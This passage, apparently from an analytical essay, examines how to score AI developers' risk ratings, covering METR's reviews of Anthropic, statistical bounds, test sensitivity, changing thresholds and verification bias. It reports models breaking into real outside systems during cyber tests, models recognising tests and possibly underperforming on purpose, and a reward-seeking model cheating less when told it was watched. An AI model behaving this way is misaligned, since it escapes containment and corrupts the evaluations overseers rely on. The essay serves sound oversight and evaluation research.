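METR has reviewed five of these assessments, starting with the pilot report in October 2025. Its May 2026 review of the February rating for automated research is the most critical. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had given automated research about five pages, compared with about 45 for sabotage.

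Much of the case rested on a survey of how Anthropic's employees used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers from surveys like this. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR objected that the argument covered only full automation. AI could greatly speed up research while people still did part of the work, and that could be dangerous too.

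METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the "very low" rating if the original report had been its only evidence. It agreed with the rating because of evidence that had emerged since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own test results and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a field of research.

The objection about partial automation soon mattered. The November estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating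 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR still accepted the "low" rating for the July models.

The August misalignment rating had a lighter review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing from it.

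METR's agreement is some evidence that the ratings were about right at the time, but weaker evidence that Anthropic's next rating will be right. A company that reaches a correct conclusion from a poor survey may have used better judgement than it wrote down, or it may have been lucky, and a reviewer who sees only the written survey can't tell which.

### Why quiet periods prove little

In its March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) agreed with the "very low" risk rating partly because people had used the model for several weeks without a major incident. How strongly this supports the rating depends on how many such periods there have been, and on how likely a period without a major incident would be if the rating were wrong.

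Suppose that each of n independent cases has the same chance p of ending in a catastrophe. The chance that all of them end quietly is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a quiet record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Cases with no catastrophe | 95% upper bound on the chance per case |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
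| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

For large n the bound is about 3/n. Anthropic has rated sabotage or misalignment risk for four successive generations of models (Opus 4, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, and the models it had in July 2026). If none of them causes a catastrophe, that record alone will still be compatible with a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe each time. Nobody thinks the risk was anywhere near that high, but that judgement rests on other evidence. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand would take 2,995 cases without a catastrophe, or about a thousand years for a company that published three risk reports a year.

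A comparison of two specific risk levels shows the same weakness. The true risk in a period might be either 0.1 per cent, which might count as "very low", or 5 per cent, which would be alarming. The chance that the period passes without incident is 99.9 per cent in the first case and 95 per cent in the second. A reader who initially thought the two levels equally likely should, after such a period, give the lower one only a 51 per cent chance.

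Anthropic's definition of sabotage also includes actions that raise the chance of a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of a future model. A period can therefore seem free of incidents even though sabotage has already occurred.

The absence of reports is stronger evidence for a claim when people would probably have reported that it was false. METR, for example, pointed out that nobody had reported Opus 4.6 automating a field of research. Many customers had a reason to try, and success would have been worth announcing. Suppose there was a 90 per cent chance of a credible public report if the model had the ability, and a 1 per cent chance of a mistaken one if it did not. The absence of any report would then lower the probability that the model had the ability from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. By contrast, a few months without a reported catastrophe are almost no evidence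 that the risk was rated correctly, because a catastrophe was improbable in either case.

### A method for borrowers who never default

Banks face a similar problem with their safest customers. A bank may have lent to hundreds of governments and large companies without a default, but its regulator will not accept zero as the estimated risk. Katja Pluto and Dirk Tasche proposed a solution in 2005 for these loans, which bankers call low-default portfolios.

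Their method assumes that the bank has ranked its grades correctly, and finds the highest default rate for each grade that is consistent with the bank's default record. The safest grade can be at most as risky as the grades below it. In the worst case all the grades are equally risky, so the bank can use the borrowers in every grade to calculate the bound for the safest. For the next grade down, it leaves out the borrowers in the safest grade, because they may have avoided default by being safer.

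Here is the calculation for an invented set of 60 AI risk ratings, none of which a catastrophe followed.

| Rating | Cases | Upper bound from these cases alone | Cases counted by Pluto and Tasche's method | Upper bound by their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 10 | 26% | 60 | 4.9% |
| Low | 20 | 14% | 50 | 5.8% |
| Moderate | 30 | 9.5% | 30 | 9.5% |

Calculating each rating's bound separately gives "very low" the highest bound, only because that group is the smallest. Pluto and Tasche's method puts the bounds in the same order as the ratings and cuts the one for "very low" by four-fifths. If a few catastrophes had occurred, the bank or developer would use the same groups but replace the zero-event formula with the ordinary binomial bound.

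The improvement depends on the grades being in the right order. Credit agencies have decades of data on defaults to support that assumption. Testers of AI residual-risk ratings are partly trying to find out whether the order is right, so they can't use the method to show that "very low" means less danger than "low".

The cases also have to be independent. Anthropic's models share training methods and monitoring systems, so a blind spot in one assessment is likely to recur in the next. If the 60 cases formed ten groups whose members would all fail or survive together, the bound for "very low" would return to 26 per cent. Pluto and Tasche also provide a version for borrowers whose defaults are correlated, which gives higher bounds. The confidence level matters a lot too. Lowering it from 95 to 50 per cent reduces the bound for "very low" in the table from 4.9 to 1.1 per cent.

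### Testing the premises instead

A catastrophe may never happen, but the premises behind a rating can fail often and in plain sight. For its August misalignment rating, Anthropic divided misalignment into the kinds it already knew about, severe kinds that would appear across most situations, and severe kinds that would appear only in particular contexts. For each, it broke the risk into factors:

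risk = chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Mowshowitz accepts that the formula is true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its inputs. The formula is mainly useful for showing which findings should change the rating. For example, if safeguards turn out to miss twice as much of the harm as Anthropic thought, the risk from that kind of misalignment doubles.

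Estimating the factors one at a time can mislead, because the same hidden fact may affect several of them. Anthropic's first premise is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to pursue an aim without revealing it in their reasoning or actions. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this premise were false. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the models have such capabilities, and the other figures are as follows.

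| | Chance of severe hidden misalignment | Share of harm that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|
| No covert capabilities (90% likely) | 1% | 20% |
| Covert capabilities (10% likely) | 20% | 80% |
| Average | 2.9% | 26% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.75 per cent of the possible harm. Calculating each row separately and then averaging gives 1.8 per cent, because the situation that makes misalignment more likely also weakens the safeguards. Evidence against the first premise would therefore matter more than evidence against most of the others.

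#### The missing weapons filters

Anthropic's "very low" rating for known weapons in February is the clearest case of a rating whose premise failed. Anthropic based it partly on classifiers that block dangerous requests in real time, on checks of past conversations, and on vetting the people it exempted from the classifiers. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, until April 2026, the classifiers did not work on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

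A software setting meant for Anthropic's own staff had turned off the classifiers' blocking and the record of what they would have blocked, so nothing reached the monitoring systems. The gap affected about 50,000 contractors and 133 million exchanges. Clubic adds that outside firms had recruited and vetted the contractors, and that many of these firms could not have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker. The February report had not included these platforms as a source of risk, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT.

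After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the affected exchanges for dangerous biology. It flagged 1,197 exchanges, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Reviewers read those 62 and a sample of 30 of the tests. They found no clear malicious use, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

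This makes widespread misuse unlikely, but it can't exclude one or two attackers, and one may be enough for a biological weapon. If the search had a 50 per cent chance of catching each attacker, it would miss a single attacker half the time, and if there were four, it would miss them all about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴).

The finding shows that the safeguards did not cover everyone with access, but it does not change Anthropic's estimate of what its models can do. Anthropic also concluded more broadly that other problems it did not know about had become more likely. Another example soon followed in April 2026, when contractors at a data-labelling firm exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, and kept it for weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but had to learn about it from an outside source.

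#### The test breaches

The breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 affect different premises. Its models got into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an evaluation partner built the tests and told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found the three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

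That search missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth breach, from January 2026, by an early version of Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

These breaches weaken the premise of containment, that a model under test can't reach the outside world, and the premise that Anthropic would soon notice if a model did something dangerous. Mowshowitz stresses the second because Anthropic didn't notice the breaches until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. The January breach is the more awkward one for the February report because that report's sabotage rating was mainly about Opus 4.6, and an early version of the model had already broken into a real system without Anthropic knowing.

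It is less clear whether the breaches weaken the premise that the models lack dangerous goals. A model that believes it is in an exercise may attack a target because the exercise calls for it. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic at first attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration and not to misaligned goals, but it later withdrew from that position, according to a list of criticisms by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces. None of the breaches was sabotage as the February report defined it, since that definition concerns a model tampering with the organisation that uses it, so they count against the rating only if they weaken its premises.

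#### A model reviews its own rating

Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 review the misalignment section of the August report, with access to many internal messages, confidential documents and source code. The review took 24 minutes. Clubic reports that it described the section as honest and broadly faithful to what Anthropic believed, but described one passage as more reassuring than the facts allowed. Anthropic's mechanism for keeping certain material out of its training data had failed repeatedly for a body of alignment research.

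Mowshowitz connects this criticism with the premise that Anthropic's alignment tests would probably reveal severe misalignment. If a model has trained on research about how models deceive their testers, good behaviour in those tests may be less reassuring. Mythos 5's general approval should count for little, because it was one of the two main models that the section assessed. The specific criticism is more useful because people at Anthropic could check it, and iXBT reports that the company accepted it as fair.

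### When rising ratings are a sign of bias

Another test looks at how a forecaster's probabilities change over time. Suppose someone estimates the chance of one fixed event, then updates the estimate as evidence arrives. If the estimates are well calibrated, today's figure should equal the average of the figures the forecaster might give tomorrow:

p(today) = expected value of p(tomorrow)

Anyone who expects, on average, to raise an estimate next month already has a reason to raise it now, so revisions should not drift in a predictable direction.

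The rule concerns the average size of revisions, not how many go up or down. For example, if the current estimate is 10 per cent, new evidence might have a 20 per cent chance of raising it to 30 per cent and an 80 per cent chance of lowering it to 5 per cent. The average is still 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 per cent, although four revisions in five are downward. Estimates of a rare danger usually follow this pattern, with small decreases in most months and an occasional large increase, so one sharp increase is not a sign of a fault.

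A fault in forecasting shows only over many revisions. In this example, revisions have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 25 independent forecasts, the standard error of the average revision would be 10/√25, or 2 points, so an average rise of 3 points could easily be luck. With 100 forecasts, the standard error would be 1 point, and the same rise would be strong evidence that the forecaster starts too low.

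Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" differs from this kind of drift because the event being rated changed. In February the company was mainly assessing Opus 4.6, and in August it was assessing Mythos 5 and an even more capable internal model called Model 2. Mowshowitz describes the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview alone as equal to several ordinary releases. A higher rating for more capable models does not imply that the earlier rating was wrong. Anthropic had also reorganised its categories and rewritten some of its thresholds in the meantime, so the question was slightly different too.

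The classifier gap counts as a real revision because the filters were off during a period that Anthropic had already rated, and only the company's knowledge of that period changed between February and August. ai.rud.is describes the new weapons rating as a retroactive downgrade of Anthropic's position. The January breach took place before the February report, so it is also new information about the past. So is METR's view that July's models may already have reached the early warning threshold for automated research.

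All of these point towards more danger than Anthropic had recognised. METR's review in May points the other way, because evidence that appeared after the release of Opus 4.6 strengthened the case for "very low". Four revisions are far too few to establish a drift. They are also not a fair sample, because a company will announce that its filters were off for eleven months, but not that another month has passed without such a discovery. Each of those uneventful months should lower the risk estimate slightly.

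Anthropic could collect a fair sample of revisions if each new report also re-rated the risk covered by the previous one. The new rating would be a numerical range that takes account of everything learned since, with the models, safeguards and definition of harm held fixed. Reports every three to six months, each covering three dangers, would produce 6 to 12 revisions a year. On the scale of the example above, an average upward drift of 10 points would be detectable after about ten revisions, or less than two years. A drift of 3 points would take eight years or more to detect.

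## Evaluation error and changing thresholds

The comparisons so far rely on the later evaluation being accurate. But a weak test can miss an ability the model has, and a developer may redefine a threshold between issuing a rating and announcing the evaluation result. Either can make the rating look more or less accurate than it was.

### How much the method changes the score

A test score depends on both the model and how the testers ran the test. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives striking examples. Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety.

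| Test | Weaker method | Stronger method | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of RE-Bench, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51 | Anthropic ran the first, METR the second |
| One set of Meta's cyber tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers used better elicitation |
| Google DeepMind's AI research test | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | Several attempts instead of one |

RE-Bench is a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 when Anthropic tested it, so changing the tester affected the score ten times as much as changing the model. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman thinks it should have explained why.

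Counting several attempts is often more realistic than counting one, because a user who can recognise a good answer needs only one. A model that solves a task one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Anthropic once planned to count any success in ten tries as a pass, but by 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI were giving their models a single attempt at AI research tasks.

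Stein-Perlman calls his examples cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. They show how large the gap can be but don't establish its usual size. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available, and found that all three listed the elicitation conditions poorly. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing or picking the best of several answers, but it believed the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

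Evaluation methods still affected results in 2026, when GPT-5's time horizon jumped on METR's new tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues that existing tests of covert abilities plausibly fail to bring out models' best performance.

### How a correct warning comes to look false

In the RE-Bench case, Anthropic's test of Sonnet 3.6 came after METR's and was weaker. If someone had warned that the model could score at least 0.4, METR's result would have confirmed the warning, but a scorer using Anthropic's later result would have recorded a false alarm.

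Poor elicitation lowers scores, which makes warnings look less accurate and claims that a model is below a threshold look more accurate. Other errors raise scores, for example when a model has memorised published answers, as OpenAI suspected Astra had on ExploitBench.

The problem is hardest to notice when the developer and the later tester use the same weak method, because their results will agree and seem to confirm each other. A scorer who checks only whether the developer's conclusion was right would also miss the problem. According to Stein-Perlman, Meta correctly concluded that its model lacked dangerous cyber abilities, but its tests could not support that conclusion.

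### Correcting for an imperfect test

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an unreliable screening test. They describe the test with two numbers. Applied to AI, sensitivity is the share of models with the ability that the test detects, and specificity is the share of models without the ability that it correctly clears. The observed rate of positive results combines true positives and false ones:

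observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a test with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95 finds a dangerous ability in 20 of 100 models. The corrected rate is

(0.20 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15/0.55 ≈ 27 per cent

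About 27 of the 100 models have the ability. The test detects 16 of them, misses 11, and wrongly flags 4 of the other 73. The correction also widens the 95 per cent interval, from 13 to 29 per cent for the observed rate to 14 to 44 per cent for the corrected rate.

This can change the verdict on a developer. In the next example, outsiders run the same test on 20 models that a developer rated High and 20 that it rated below High.

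| Developer's rating | Positive tests | Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 of 20 | 40% | 64% |
| Below High | 2 of 20 | 10% | 9% |

Before the correction, 12 of the 20 High ratings look like false alarms, but the corrected estimate is that about 5 of those 12 models probably have the ability. The correction also widens the gap between the tiers from 30 percentage points to 55. An imperfect test shrinks any such gap, multiplying it by sensitivity + specificity − 1, as long as the test works equally well on both tiers.

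### When nobody knows the sensitivity

Measuring an evaluation's sensitivity requires a set of models already known to have the ability being tested. In medicine, a slower but more reliable test can often identify the patients who have a disease. Dangerous abilities have no such test, because testers can't have a model carry out the dangerous act.

A model's failure on a substitute task is reassuring only if every route to the harm requires the skill the task measures. That is hard to establish for AI systems acting on their own, because they may find routes that people would not think of. A test's sensitivity also changes with each new model and set of tools, so last year's figure may not apply this year.

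Researchers could get a partial answer by training a model to hide a known ability and counting how often testers recover it. The result would apply only to abilities hidden in that way.

A scorer can instead repeat the correction over a range of plausible values. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis, using "sensitivity" in a different sense. The table shows the results for an observed rate of 20 per cent.

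| Sensitivity | Specificity 0.90 | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 33% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 20% | 27% | 33% |
| 0.80 | 14% | 20% | 25% |
| 1.00 | 11% | 16% | 20% |

The true rate could be anywhere from 11 to 50 per cent. The scorer can also calculate how inaccurate the test would have to be to overturn a disputed verdict. Suppose a critic calls a developer alarmist because fewer than 30 per cent of the models it warned about had the ability. With a specificity of 0.95, the corrected rate reaches 30 per cent if the sensitivity is 0.55 or lower, which means the test misses at least 45 per cent of the models that have the ability. The two sides then disagree about whether the test misses that many, and a retest with better elicitation would help to settle that.

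### Models that recognise a test

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that some of its models had done this. The company thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers can detect. It also warned that a model could underperform on purpose because a person had instructed it to or because it was trying to improve its chances of deployment.

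Mowshowitz describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means. On a coding test called ImpossibleCode, this version cheated significantly less when the setup was described as a test for cheating. The same description made no significant difference before this training. The experiment measured cheating and not a dangerous ability, but it shows that training can make a model's test results depend on the test's stated purpose.

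OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz adds that the newer model did slightly worse on the biology tests for the High tier. He worries that it might have underperformed deliberately, though more from a general concern about such behaviour than from the scores.

This kind of error may grow with capability, because a more capable model is probably better at recognising a test and adjusting its behaviour. Sensitivity would then be lower for the higher tiers, as in this invented example with no false positives.

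| Tier | Models with the ability | Sensitivity of the test | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 0.90 | 36% |
| Critical | 60% | 0.50 | 30% |

The developer ranked the tiers correctly, but the test results reverse the order. Correcting both tiers' results with the same average sensitivity would not fix this, so a sensitivity analysis should include cases where the test is less sensitive for higher tiers. A small token budget could cause the same bias because it limits recent models the most.

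High scores are much less vulnerable to this error. A model can hold back an ability, but it can't take over a simulated network without the skill to do so. GPT-6 Astra's successes on AISI's hardest range are therefore good evidence of ability whether or not it recognised the test. Conclusions based on low scores, such as a finding that a model is below Critical in biology, are doubtful. Kumari reports that Anthropic is making its tests more realistic, for example by basing scenarios on transcripts of real internal work. Anthropic also plans to keep using evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring models after deployment.

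### Tests at their ceiling

A test is saturated when nearly every model scores close to the maximum. It can no longer separate adjacent tiers, because models with and without the more dangerous ability all pass. Its specificity for the higher tier is therefore near zero, which makes the correction almost useless. For example, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.05, 96 passes out of 100 imply that 20 per cent of the models have the ability, while 97 passes imply 40 per cent.

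Developers sometimes keep citing a test after this point. In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic described its LAB-Bench biology test as saturated and no longer considered it valid for ruling out danger. Stein-Perlman points out that Anthropic did not mention this in its Claude 4 report and said only that its models were below the test's threshold.

Anthropic's tests of automated research have also become too easy for its latest models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Claude Opus 4.6 saturated most of the autonomy tests, so the company's judgement rested mainly on the 16-person staff survey that METR had criticised. When Anthropic announced on 10 February 2026 that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, it acknowledged that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Claude Mythos Preview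 then beat the best human performance on every task in the set, according to *Section 2*, a collection of notes on the model's system card.

A task with no maximum score can still show progress. In one of Anthropic's tasks, the model has to make a piece of code run faster. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speed-up and Opus 4.6 a 190-fold one. But the older Opus 4.5 had reached 252-fold, so a single best result on one task is not a reliable way to rank models.

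In CoBench, Anthropic's newer test, models must find the causes of problems that the company has already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85 per cent could replace its research staff. Mowshowitz reports scores well below that: 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview, 50.3 for Mythos 5 and 62.8 for Model 2. However, Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, which lowers that model's score more than the others'. The scores therefore probably understate its lead over Mythos 5 and overstate Model 2's lead over it.

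### Thresholds that changed between rating and result

Even a perfect test can't compare two statements that define the danger differently. These revisions affect the record from 2025 and 2026.

| In force from | Policy | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Dropped the tiers below High and the persuasion category, and moved autonomous replication to a list of risks for further research |
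| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Stopped defining future safety levels, and dropped nuclear, radiological and cyber dangers |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.1 | Doubled progress in AI means overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.3 | For novel weapons, "significantly help" became "functionally substitute" for scarce experts |
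| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | A speed-up from AI does not count if other factors cancel it out and overall progress does not accelerate |

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report was its first full report to apply the last three changes. OpenAI is rewriting its framework, which will add another break in the record. Most of the existing framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

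#### The developers' reasons and the critics' reply

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it wanted "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The Decoder reports that a risk now has to meet five criteria to count. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet them, but Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. Another critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, considered the new structure more sensible but was moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cyber.

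Anthropic's main reason for changing its rules is that fixed rules become outdated. In its changelog, Anthropic argues that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants, and that lists of required safeguards were too rigid. It revised the weapons threshold to better match the danger it had in mind. The threshold for automated research is meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement, and Anthropic admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

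Critics reply that flexible rules don't bind anyone. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. He also suspects that Anthropic dropped cyber dangers from the policy because its models would have passed every test. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, is more sympathetic in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It considers honesty about constraints better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

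The revision of the weapons threshold matters most for scoring. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may give significant help to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. That help might have been enough under the earlier wording. Mowshowitz accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but he worries about ignoring other routes to a new weapon. He would let a company loosen a rule on good evidence, but would require much stronger reasons when a model is about to trigger that rule. The dates of the revisions can't show whether Anthropic loosened this threshold when a model was about to trigger it.

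#### Scoring under the original wording

A scorer should judge each statement under the threshold wording in force when the developer made it. Otherwise a developer could make a wrong statement right by rewriting the threshold, or could appear to have misjudged a model when only the definition had changed. The scorer has to compare the new evidence with the old wording and can't rely on the developer's later announcements, because those use the new wording.

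| Statement | Wording in force | Later development | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2025: High in biology is near | OpenAI's first framework | ChatGPT agent treated as High under the second | Came true, if precautions count |
| Outside forecasts of OpenAI's persuasion rating for 2025 | OpenAI's first framework | OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 | Open until April 2025, then censored |
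| Anthropic, 10 February 2026: Opus 4.6 is below the research threshold | Version 2.2: full automation of entry-level AI research | November filing that the company has met a threshold for doubled progress | The filing doesn't settle it |
| Anthropic, August 2026: its models are below the novel-weapons threshold | "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts | Suppose a trial finds significant help but not substitution | Not refuted |

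OpenAI made its biology forecast seven weeks before the new framework came out. When it repeated the forecast that April, it described the coming event as helping "novices create known biological threats", which is close to the new definition of High, so the revision probably doesn't affect the forecast's score. Anthropic's 2025 forecast that its next model would need ASL-3 also came true, but the company had relaxed that security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. The forecast about the model still counts, though a forecast about how well Anthropic would protect it would need a separate score.

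Sometimes the original wording is too vague to settle whether a threshold was met. Suppose AI tools double researchers' productivity but other factors slow progress, so models improve at the same overall pace as before. In March 2026, a reader of version 3.0 could reasonably have thought this would meet Anthropic's threshold, since Anthropic later conceded that its wording allowed either reading. Since July, the answer has clearly been no. In this case, a scorer should mark a forecast from March as undecided rather than apply July's answer to it.

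A study of whether models are becoming more dangerous must instead apply one definition to every model. For novel weapons, a scorer could judge all of Anthropic's models once under "significantly help" and once under "functionally substitute", then publish both sets of verdicts. If a model crosses the first threshold but not the second, its official status depends on the change of wording in May.

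## Selection, dependence and the effect of acting on a warning

A record of ratings and results can mislead even when the tests are accurate and the thresholds are stable. Testers may check some models and ignore others, statements from one company may repeat the same mistake, and a warning may lead people to prevent the harm it describes.

### Models that nobody checks

Outside testers have more reason to examine a model that its developer calls dangerous. In an invented example, a developer rates 10 models High and 20 lower. Testers check all the High models but only a quarter of the others.

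| Developer's rating | Models | Tested | Ability found | Estimated number with the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Below High | 20 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The developer had rated High eight of the nine models that testers found dangerous, or 89 per cent. This figure leaves out 15 lower-rated models that nobody tested. If one in five of those is also dangerous, as in the tested group, there are three more dangerous models, and the developer rated only 8 of 12 High, or 67 per cent.

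Medical researchers call this distortion verification bias, and the correction in the last column comes from Begg and Greenes. The bias arises because doctors rarely order a biopsy for someone whose screening result was normal. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, leaving out the unchecked patients makes a screening test look better than it is at detecting disease and worse than it is at ruling it out in healthy people. Similarly, selective testing makes this developer appear to miss fewer models with the ability than it does, and to overrate more models without it. Among the tested models without the ability, the developer had rated four of six below High (67 per cent), but the corrected figure is 16 of 18 (89 per cent).

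Verification bias can have a large effect. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of breast cancer diagnosis, correcting for it lowered the estimated share of cancers that the procedure caught from 97 to 86 per cent. The bias is also easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, 54 per cent of which had verification bias.

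The correction assumes that, within each tier, whether testers check a model is unrelated to whether it has the ability. If testers picked the lower-rated models that worried them most, the true share would be between 67 and 89 per cent. If the developer kept its most capable models away from testers, the share could be below 67 per cent. In the worst case, all 15 unchecked models have the ability, and the developer caught only 8 of 24, or 33 per cent. Without the assumption, the test results show only that the share is between 33 and 89 per cent.

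A scorer can make the assumption more plausible by dividing the models into smaller groups. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version of the correction that estimates a separate rate for each combination of results when patients have had several screening tests. A scorer could similarly separate a company's leading models from its small ones. Suppose the 20 lower-rated models include 8 leading models and 12 small ones. Testers checked four of the leading models and found the ability in one, and they checked one small model and did not find it. The estimate becomes two dangerous models among the leading ones and none among the small ones, so the developer caught 8 of 10. However, the estimate for all 12 small models depends on a single test.

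Small numbers are a problem even without dividing the data further. Only one of the five lower-rated models had the ability. If testers had found none, the corrected share would be 100 per cent, and if they had found two, it would be 50 per cent. The simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found that these methods were inadequate when there were few false negatives, which in medicine are patients who have the disease but were cleared by the screening test. AI ratings will probably have few known false negatives for years.

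### Who gets access

Anyone can test a public model, though usually with its safeguards on. Testing an unreleased one requires the developer's permission. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to their major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, said its members use outside assessments "where appropriate".

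Even testers with early access often saw only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour and was seeking embedded access for itself, but the point about timing is sound. A sample of released models also leaves out internal models, which may be more capable and have fewer safeguards.

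Some developers publish too little for anyone to check their risk judgments. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, compared what eight developers had disclosed about a leading model by late 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported tests of automated AI research. xAI reported biology and cyber tests but no risk classification. The institute found no mention of dangerous-capability tests for DeepSeek or Alibaba, and almost nothing for Z.ai. A study of risk ratings therefore covers the companies most willing to publish them, so a good result would not show that other developers judge their models well.

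In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have carried this out differently. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access at Anthropic, with METR at the top and SecureBio at the bottom. OpenAI signed up four organisations in November, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives the main terms for the organisations whose conditions are clearest.

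| Evaluator | What the company provides | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six staff with roughly the access of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings on risk |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | A review of the chemical and biological chapter of the August report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
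| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
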